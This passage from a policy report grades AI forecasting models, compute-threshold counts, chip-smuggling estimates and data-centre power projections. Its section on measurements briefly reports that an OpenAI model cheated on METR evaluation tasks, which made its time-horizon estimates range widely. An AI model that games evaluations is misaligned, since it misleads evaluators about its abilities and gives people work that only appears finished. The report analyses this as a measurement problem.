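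S is software efficiency, and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of human labour, C is compute and *f* is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and β again measures how fast improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how steeply automation rises with capability.

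Dividing L by 1 − f represents people concentrating on whatever AI can't do. If AI does 99% of the work, the same staff can give 100 times as much labour to each remaining task. But extra labour has diminishing returns. Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, and at 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of only 2.5.

The second equation largely determines the date. Kwa assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The table shows how long AI would take at that rate to go from doing 50% of the work to doing 99%, for values of 1/v within his range. The figures are rough because they ignore the speed-up from automation and the slower growth in compute that he expects after 2029.

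| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 1 million-fold | 5.4 years |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | 7.5 years |

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. In his sensitivity analysis, *v* and β affect the date most. He describes the parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. He doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

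His main complaint about the larger model concerns the input that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing only this input, to plain exponential growth, moves the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo made the same switch with his own settings and got 2034, or 2030 with the faster recent trend. The effect of this input therefore depends strongly on the others, an interaction that testing inputs one at a time can miss.

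Kwa's model leaves out time horizons, which are badly measured, so it is less sensitive to errors in them. He still has to guess how capability turns into automation, and that guess now enters the model through *v*. But *v* could be measured, for example by repeating the same study of AI's usefulness every few months.

Kwa would have liked to run his model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025. When *f* is close to zero, the labour term is just L, whatever the values of *v* and E. A good fit to 2015 data would therefore show that the model represents human research well, but would not test how it represents automation. The AI Futures Model's simulations start in 2012 and have the same limitation. A useful backtest needs several years of measured changes in *f*, and that period has only just begun.

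### Whether agreement between models is confirmation

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. He removed research taste, superexponential growth and full automation, and the simplified model still predicted very powerful AI in the 2030s. Rejecting the 2025 model's superexponential curve is therefore not enough to dismiss every early date.

The agreement between Kwa's forecast and the AI Futures Model is weak evidence that the date is right, because Kwa started from that model and kept its formula for software progress and its S-shaped curve for automation. His forecast for compute after 2030 also approximates that model's. If compute grows more slowly than both assume, both forecasts will be wrong. The dates also refer to different milestones, and 99% automation of AI research is harder to reach than full automation of coding.

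The three methods that agreed in August share even more, including their authors, their compute forecast and most of their equations. The group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards parameter values that confirmed its members' views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameter values, but Lifland had seen the simpler uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

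METR's November estimate also fits poorly with Kwa's model. In that model, AI can speed up research by a factor of 1.7 only if it already does about 93% of the work with α at 0.2, or 78% even with α at 0.35. Kwa assumed 25 to 50% at the start of 2026, and a typical run would have reached perhaps 60% by November. The estimate may be too high, or the two related models may share an error about how much automation helps.

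According to AI Futures Project, the GATE model from the research organisation Epoch AI bases the compute needed for human-level AI on comparisons with the human brain, then divides software and hardware research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. Unlike Kwa's model, GATE also represents the wider economy, where AI's effects feed back into further AI progress. With median parameters, it predicts human-level AI in 2034.

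Agreement with GATE is somewhat better evidence, because GATE doesn't use time horizons. But it also assumes that enough effective compute produces human-level AI, so it can't test that assumption. GATE is a more natural starting point for a finance ministry interested in growth or wages, provided the ministry doesn't rely on it for what happens after AI research is fully automated, which GATE doesn't claim to model well.

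### The measurements behind the models

METR has revised its time horizons several times. In the version it released in January 2026, horizons since 2024 had doubled every 89 days. In March, a correction to one of its modelling choices cut recent horizons by up to 20%. In May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because too few of them are long. In June, it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

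The next table converts these differences into months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months. It includes the gap between 50% and 80% success rates and a finding from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to verify.

| Difference in measurement | Ratio between horizons | Equivalent progress |
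|---|---|---|
| Before or after the March correction | Up to 1.25 (a cut of 20%) | About 1 month |
| 50% or 80% success | About 5 | 9 months |
| Easy-to-verify tasks or METR's | About 20 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by how METR scores cheating | At least 25 | At least 18 months |

The March correction has little effect on a forecast, but the way cheating is scored has a large one. It isn't obviously right to count every cheated task as a success, because an employer can't use work that only appears to be finished. Nor is it obviously right to count every one as a failure, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

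The Redwood result raises a problem of validity as well as precision. Redwood Research adds that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as METR's. A system with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 200 hours of easily checked programming but only about 4 hours of a company's ordinary work. A forecaster has to decide which of these horizons to use when judging whether a system qualifies as an automated coder.

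Measuring longer horizons will be expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to do each task. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might give up on measuring them by 2027. That could be when forecasters most need to know whether growth is exponential or superexponential.

Uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a less useful measure. Surveys probably overestimate uplift. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive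 on average, at a time when METR thought overall progress had only doubled. Both figures could be right if research is short of computing power, but an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

In the November assessment, the newest important measurement, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express reports their estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to an earlier growth rate of 1, which gives the factor of about 1.7 that was unexpected under the AI Futures Model.

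Other reasonable choices give less dramatic results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. At 1.4, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.3, a much less unlikely result under the model. METR makes clear that the 80% is also a guess.

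Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Still, the measurement that changed the forecasts most is one of the hardest to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

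Such estimates already affect safety decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The track record so far

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for people to score. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, found that progress was about a month behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2025, which it noted were the easiest to verify. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, it put the figure at 70 to 90%. It also admitted some misses. For instance, there was no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

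AI's contribution to research looked far behind schedule in these reviews, at only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted in February. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Much of that change probably came from new information about unreleased models, so the earlier grades were least reliable for the quantity on which the later part of the scenario depends.

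Forecasters who expected slower progress have also made mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These results are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but they don't validate the models that predict fast progress, because a forecaster who is right about benchmarks can still misjudge how much they matter.

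When rival models agree at first, accurate short-range forecasts are weak evidence for any one model's long-range forecasts. The next table compares the 2025 model's exponential and superexponential curves, both starting from a 15-minute horizon.

| Time from start | Exponential | Superexponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 1.1 |
| 36 months | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | 155 |

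After nine months, no measurement of time horizons is precise enough to tell the two curves apart, so a forecaster using either would have an excellent record. After three years, at least one curve would be wrong by a factor of 12 or more, even if the truth lay halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

Short-range failures are more informative than successes. If AI had progressed at a tenth of the scenario's pace, people should have stopped planning around its 2027 timeline. Short-range tests are also more useful when they measure the mechanism behind the long-range forecast, which here is how much AI speeds up AI research. Even then, new data may not narrow the range of likely dates. AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of slow progress could leave the group less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

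### A trial grading

Suppose a government wants to use the AI Futures Model to decide by what year it should be ready for AI that automates AI research. A wrong answer could be catastrophic, and the model's influence would be moderate because ministers would also see other forecasts. Under NASA's matrix, the model would have to meet the full standard.

The grades below are an unofficial reading of the public evidence up to November 2026, which neither NASA nor the model's authors have endorsed.

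| Factor | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Building the model** | | |
| Data pedigree | Published time horizons, but many parameters are guesses | 1 |
| Verification | Public code and a better-tested program than in 2025, but the group had to correct results within days of release | 1 |
| Validation | Specialists take the concept seriously, but no test covers a period of extensive automation | 1 |
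| Technical review | Informal public comments and Kwa's simplified version | 1 |
| Management | No published procedures for developing the model | 0 |
| **Using the model** | | |
| Similarity to past uses | Regular forecasts by its authors, but no known use for a decision like this | 1 |
| Input pedigree | Staff surveys, private estimates and a compute forecast that was eight months old in August | 1 |
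| Uncertainty | Ranges for the parameters and three ways to date the automated coder, but known factors left out | 2 |
| Robustness | Published sensitivity tests and alternative settings | 2 |
| Technical review | Informal comments on the results | 1 |
| Management | A dated public record of changes and the reasons for them | 1 |

Another reviewer could reasonably change several of these grades by one point, but a 3 would be harder to justify for any item. Some grades are low because nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research. A government could raise others cheaply by paying an independent team to rebuild the program from its description and asking the authors to record each quarter's raw output before new data arrive.

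The model is already good enough for some decisions. It can help a government choose what to measure, because its results depend clearly on uplift and on how automation grows with capability. A regular, well-designed uplift study would be useful under almost any model settings. The model can also support preparations that cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, such as training officials to assess AI companies' claims.

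The model is not adequate for timing an expensive programme that is useful only if the milestone arrives in one particular year, because its medians have moved too far and too often. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so officials need to adjust them for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. If the model gives a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by some date, and officials see a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

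Comparing policies with the model requires different evidence. AI Futures Project says the August version can predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. To rank such policies, the model has to respond correctly to a cut in compute, and no government has yet made a cut that could test this. The model can show what follows if compute for experiments is the main bottleneck. Before a minister relies on the ranking, someone should check whether it holds if labour or data is the bottleneck instead.

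## Models behind compute thresholds, chip export limits and power planning

Governments can't measure what an AI system will be able to do before a company trains it, but they can try to count the computation used in training, the chips that perform it and the electricity those chips use. Compute thresholds, export limits and plans for new power lines all depend on these counts. Officials rely on models because there are no counts yet for the next few years, and none for smuggled chips even for last year.

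### How many AI models will cross a threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Laws in California and New York apply to AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds use training compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities that are much harder to measure, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

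A regulator needs to know how many AI models it will have to supervise. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published a forecast for this purpose in April 2025. Their program works as follows:

1. It multiplies the world's AI compute by about 4.1 each year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. It assigns 40% of the compute to training AI models that companies release, and 30% from 2027. The rest goes to running AI models and to experiments.
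3. It draws at random the share of training compute that the year's largest AI model uses, mostly between 5% and 50%.
4. It divides the compute among AI models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in size received 8 to 13 times as much compute in total.
5. It adds AI models of each size until the compute runs out, and counts those above the threshold.

The table shows the median of 1,000 runs, with 90% ranges in brackets.

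| Released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

A simplified version shows what drives these numbers. If each tenfold step up in size receives exactly ten times the compute, the number of AI models released in a year above a threshold T is:

N = (1/s) × ln(M / T)

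M is the training compute of the year's largest AI model, and *s* is that model's share of all training compute. In 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra was the largest, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 37% of the total. With these values, the formula gives 4.3 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the database that Kumar and Manning used contains four.

Suppose companies use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in some later year. About 8 AI models will cross 10²⁵ FLOP if the largest uses half of that total, and about 32 will if it uses a twentieth. Doubling the total has less effect, raising the count from 17 to 22 when the largest model's share is 16%, near the middle of the range. So the forecast depends heavily on how many companies train at the largest scale, and the historical data on this cover only a few years.

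Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the industry and covers every AI model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median count stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But this stability comes from the assumption that *s* falls in the same range every year. When T is a tenth of M, the formula gives 2.3/*s* however fast compute grows, or about 14 models at a share of 16%.

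In a hindcast for 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell inside the program's 90% range. But Kumar and Manning had fitted the program to data from 2017 to 2023, which weakens this evidence. The evidence is also weaker because four of the 12 counts for fixed thresholds were zeros that the program predicted with no uncertainty, and because the hindcast drew *s* from a different distribution than the forecast did.

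Counts from the first few months of 2025 match the forecast. Epoch AI, which maintains the database, had found 24 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace there would have been about 45 by the end of the year, the forecast's median. Two had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a pace of seven a year, which also matches. However, Kumar and Manning already knew these counts when they published. The counts are also partly estimates, since many companies don't disclose how much compute they use.

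The forecast's range is tolerable for deciding how many staff to hire. If each AI model takes half of one official's time, the office would need about 50 people in 2028 at the low end and 150 at the high end, but it can recount every year and hire gradually. It should also adjust for the law's scope, because the forecast includes AI models that companies offer only in China and leaves out companies that modify someone else's AI model and may come under the rules as a result.

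### Whether compute is a good stand-in for risk

A forecast of the count can't show where to put the line, because that depends on which AI models are dangerous. Gains in algorithmic efficiency make this a moving target. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of *g* each year, a level that took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁵ after this many years:

t = log 10 / log g

Published estimates of *g* run from about 3 to 60.

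| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 5 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 5 × 10²⁰ |

An ability that first appears at California's threshold drops below the EU's in about two years at the slowest rate and in seven months at the fastest. The 60-fold rate in the last row fails an extreme-value test, because it implies that within three years someone could match an AI model at the 10²⁶ line with several hundred times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That rate may describe how quickly developers catch up with a level someone else has just reached, perhaps by learning from the larger AI model's output, but it seems very unlikely to last for years. A regulator choosing when to review the threshold should still plan for less than two years, because even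 at the 6-fold rate the ability drops below the EU's threshold sooner than that.

Training compute can also misrank the capabilities of AI models released at about the same time. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February and was less capable. OpenAI had put more effort into training a smaller AI model to reason. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5. The finding also counts against step 4 of Kumar and Manning's program, which assumes companies will keep dividing compute among AI models as they did up to 2023.

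Training compute may still be a useful proxy despite one reversed pair. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as an initial filter that identifies AI models worth a closer look. As Kumar and Manning summarise the argument, compute is correlated with capability and potential risk, and officials can measure it more easily than the other inputs to an AI model. On this view, the developer of a harmless AI model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, and later tests of the model's abilities can clear it.

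Treating a compute threshold as a filter that selects AI models for closer examination is a good defence against the charge that it catches too many. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. A regulator could check by testing a random sample of them. If it tested 20 a year and found none with a worrying ability, up to about 14% of the rest could still have one, at 95% confidence. That assurance is modest, but unlike a FLOP count, it is evidence about risk. The EU's law allows action on such evidence, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk.

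### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Officials deciding how much to spend on enforcement want to know how many chips are smuggled in. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, used Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the number for 2024. The median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

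They assumed two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies outside China buy chips in small batches and pass them to Chinese sellers. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order large numbers of chips and send some of them on to China.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| First route: sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
| First route: chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Second route: cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 |
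| Second route: chips each company orders a year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Second route: share of those chips sent to China | 40% to 99% |

They gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

The first route largely determines the median. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips per seller per month, or 117,000 chips a year. If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, about 90% of the variance in the logarithm of the total comes from sales per seller, so a better count of sellers would hardly narrow the estimate.

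In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. They used this as the bottom of their range for sales per seller because some reports described single orders of 2,000 chips or more. If 17 a month were the central value instead, 75 sellers would have moved about 15,000 chips in 2024. Treating it as the minimum accounts for most of the difference between 15,000 and 140,000. The true average is probably higher than 17, since a few very large sellers can dominate a market, but journalists are also more likely to hear about large orders, which may inflate the reported average.

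Grunewald and Fist also cite online listings as signs of a large trade. They found 57 for servers, with an average stock of about 1,200 chips where the seller gave a figure, and 75 for single cards, with an average of 400. Together these would amount to nearly 100,000 chips. Some of the listings are probably fake. One of the model's inputs was also based on online sellers, so the listings aren't a separate check on the model.

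The estimate can't be checked for accuracy because nobody knows the true number. CNAS (2023) published the same pair's guess that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. They gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Their later median for 2024 is 11 times that figure. The first forecast may have been too low, but the comparison can't confirm this because both figures are estimates.

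### China's share of the world's compute

The number of smuggled chips matters to policy mainly because it affects how much compute China has. Grunewald and Fist compared smuggling with China's other sources of chips in 2024. Nvidia had reportedly shipped a million H20s, a weaker chip that was legal to export at the time. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2 to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for China's Huawei. Each Huawei chip needs two dies, and a quarter fail in packaging, so TSMC's dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The model also includes the output of SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

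On these assumptions, smuggled chips made up 1 to 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For running AI models, the median was 6%. The medians differ because Grunewald and Fist assumed that an H20 reaches 80% of its theoretical speed when running an AI model, while an H100, the most commonly smuggled chip, reaches only 12%. Adding up the chips' advertised speeds would give different shares.

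Later evidence points to a larger share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

These proportions roughly imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and its own factories, and that the world had about 22 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives China about 7% of the world's compute at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 13% at the high end. A better estimate would matter to an official who believes export limits are worthwhile as long as China has less than a tenth of the world's compute, but not to one whose cutoff is a fifth, because the whole range falls below that.

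The calculation treats the 1.2 million figure as exact, although it is uncertain too. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow. If such renting is growing, a count of chips inside China is becoming a poorer measure of what Chinese developers can use.

### How to check a hidden quantity

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain, and nearly all are then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips at both points. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong.

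Epoch AI compiled alleged cases of chip smuggling to China from indictments and news reports. The cases total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of them as reaching China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's records showed about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres, and nobody has established where the other 50,000 are.

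Epoch AI then lowers the alleged number of chips to allow for errors and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25% and about 190,000 at 80%. The central estimate of about 25% is influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little to do with chip smuggling. Epoch AI also gives the range as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note, so a reviewer should check which one the program uses.

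This estimate has a median of 530,000, and the resale estimate has a median of 700,000. The match is encouraging, but the resale estimate reuses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales, so it can't confirm the CNAS figure. The reused ranges also partly explain why Epoch AI's median for 2024 alone, 169,000 chips, is close to the CNAS median of 136,000. Epoch AI's two estimates also rely on some of the same news reports. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, which produces a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but they are only partly independent.

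Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, catching a second sample and counting how many of those are marked. The smaller the marked share, the larger the estimate. The same method could estimate the total number of cases, including those not yet found, but it needs lists compiled independently, for example from customs records and from interviews with Chinese buyers. The two lists in Epoch AI's tables aren't independent, because the five cases on both are there only because the same sources described both the purchase and the sale. With 12 cases on the first list and six on the second, the method would give an implausible total of 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 cases, which would mean that investigators had already found nearly all of them.

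A physical count would be better than any of these. An inspector could choose 300 exported chips at random and ask their owners to show them. If 30 were missing, the missing share would be about 7 to 13%, with no assumption about detection rates. Some of those chips might have been lost or resold legally, so the count would set only an upper limit on smuggling among the chips sampled. Grunewald and Fist propose two measures that would make such checks cheaper. Owners would have to report transfers of controlled chips, and software on each chip would let its owner prove it isn't in China.

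The current range is narrow enough for some decisions. The White House asked for $313 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export limits, an increase of $122 million. Epoch AI gives the CNAS estimate a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000 chips. If the extra money stopped a third of the smuggling, each chip stopped would cost about $18,000 at the low end of the range and about $460 at the high end. An official who thinks keeping a chip out of China is worth $20,000 should support the request anywhere in the range. One who thinks it is worth $5,000 should support it only if smugglers move more than about 73,000 chips a year, and the range includes numbers both above and below that.

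### Electricity for data centres

Early forecasts of computers' electricity use have a poor record. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy would soon need half of the grid's power. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the first figure was about eight times too high. Even in 2023, data centres used only 4.4% of US electricity, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, though that leaves out computers in homes and offices. Huber and Mills started from a wrong estimate of current use, so a reviewer of any such forecast should check that estimate first.

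Koomey is also one of the authors of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), which Congress requested. The report builds its estimate from the equipment upwards:

electricity = overhead × Σ (number of devices × average power × 8,760 hours)

The overhead factor covers cooling and other losses. For example, a million AI servers that draw 5 kW on average, in buildings with an overhead factor of 1.3, use 57 TWh a year. The report estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028.

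*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) compares that projection with newer data. It estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the earlier range. Its central projection is 464 TWh for 2028, in the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh for 2030.

This is only a partial test, because there is no metered total for US data centres and the 192 TWh also comes from the model. Smith and colleagues replaced the forecast of 2024 chip deliveries with reported deliveries and revised some assumptions about power, so the comparison tests the earlier inputs much more than the method. Comparing the model's results with metered electricity use from a random sample of data centres would be a stronger test.

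The new report's figure for electricity use in 2024 is about 9% higher than the first report's figure for 2023, or slightly more after revisions to the earlier years. To reach 464 TWh in 2028, use has to grow by about 25% a year. Growth could speed up that much, given how many chips companies have ordered, but the record so far includes no such jump.

The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and projected about 430 TWh for the US in 2030. The newer Berkeley figure is 50% higher. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about sales of servers and AI chips. Their own range for 2030 combines the extreme values of several inputs, but at 521 to 843 TWh it still excludes the agency's figure.

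One reason is that some of those extremes are mild. The low case reduces expected chip deliveries by 15%, but analysts cut their forecast for 2030 deliveries by as much as half between editions of the market research that the model uses. Part of that cut reflects a change in how they count chips and a shift to fewer, more powerful ones, so electricity use wouldn't fall by half. Even so, the size of the cut shows that 15% is a small allowance. The model also assumes that every chip delivered will have power, so a grid planner who uses it to judge whether supply will be sufficient is partly assuming that it will be.

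### Why grid requests overstate demand

Planners often use requests for grid connections to estimate where demand will be. In Texas, these requests have grown much faster than any forecast. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reported that large users had asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, for 226 GW by December 2025. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* put the total at 474 GW by July 2026, about 90% of it for data centres. ERCOT's highest recorded demand is 91 GW.

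These requests are implausible as a forecast when compared with the national model. Smith and colleagues' figure of 649 TWh for 2030 equals an average load of 74 GW. Data centres use only about half of the connection capacity they request, because they need spare equipment and room for maintenance, so the country would need about 148 GW of connections. Data centres in Texas alone have requested nearly three times that. If companies built all the Texas projects and used half the requested capacity, those data centres would consume about 46% as much electricity as the US used in 2024.

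Several things inflate the requests:

- **Duplicates.** A developer that wants one data centre can apply at several sites and build at the best. A Texas law of 2025 makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but a developer may also have applied in Ohio.
- **Speculation.** Some applicants have no land, permits or customers. A place in the queue may be valuable in itself if they can sell the site to someone who does.
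- **Spare capacity.** Even a finished data centre seldom draws its full allowance.
- **Timing.** Many projects will open years later than planned, if at all.

To correct for this, a planner should track each year's requests separately and compare them with what was built. Dividing operating capacity by the whole queue understates how many requests become working sites, because recent projects have had no time to finish. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides, puts this share at 0.9%, with 3.9 GW operating in March 2026 against a queue of 439 GW, most of it less than a year old. The same site implies that the queue held about 38 GW in 2022. If all 3.9 GW came from those early requests, about 10% of them had been built, and including projects approved to start up would raise the figure to about 24%.

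ERCOT is sorting the requests into groups. As of September 2026, it had admitted 362 projects to its first joint study and excluded 373, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The admitted projects still total 192 GW, more than the national model's figure for the whole country. Some applicants are disputing the decisions. Governor Greg Abbott has ordered an audit, and connections for some large data centres are on hold until it ends. ERCOT plans to present the results in December.

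### What an audit is worth

An audit, like the river town's validation study, is worth the delay only if its results could change a decision. Suppose a utility in one part of Texas has received requests for 10 GW. It thinks real demand will be either 2 GW or 5 GW, with a 40% chance of 5 GW. It can build a line for 2 GW now and add to it later at a high price, or build for 5 GW now. The costs are invented.

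| Choice | Cost if demand is 2 GW | Cost if demand is 5 GW | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for 2 GW | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Build for 5 GW | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

Without more information, the utility should build the smaller line. The larger line is better if the chance of high demand is above 50%. Perfect information would let the utility always build the right line and would lower its expected cost by $600 million, to $1.6 billion, so it should pay no more than $600 million for any study.

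In a realistic study, each applicant would be asked for a lease or deed, permits and a deposit. Suppose the result is favourable in 90% of cases where demand is high and 20% of cases where it is low. A favourable result would raise the chance of high demand from 40% to 75%, so the utility would build the larger line. An unfavourable result would lower it to 8%, and the utility would build the smaller line. The study would reduce the expected cost to $1.84 billion, which makes it worth $360 million.

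Waiting for the study also costs money. If the delay costs $500 million when the demand is real, the expected loss is $200 million, and the study is still worth $160 million. The study stops being worthwhile if that cost is more than $900 million.

The two parts of the Texas audit differ greatly in value for this decision. ERCOT is checking whether projects in the joint study have land and permits, which is the kind of evidence in the example. It is also sending 461 data centres a survey of about 130 questions on subjects such as water, ownership and effects on the community. The answers may be important for water planning or public consent. But if they are similar for real and speculative projects, the utility's estimate of the chance of high local demand stays at 40%, it builds the smaller line anyway, and the survey is worth nothing to it. A more precise national forecast would also be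 worth nothing to the utility unless it raised that estimate above 50%.

The 40% is the weakest number in the example. ERCOT could improve it with little effort by publishing how many of the gigawatts requested in each year since 2022 had leases and deposits at the time, and how many of those were later built.
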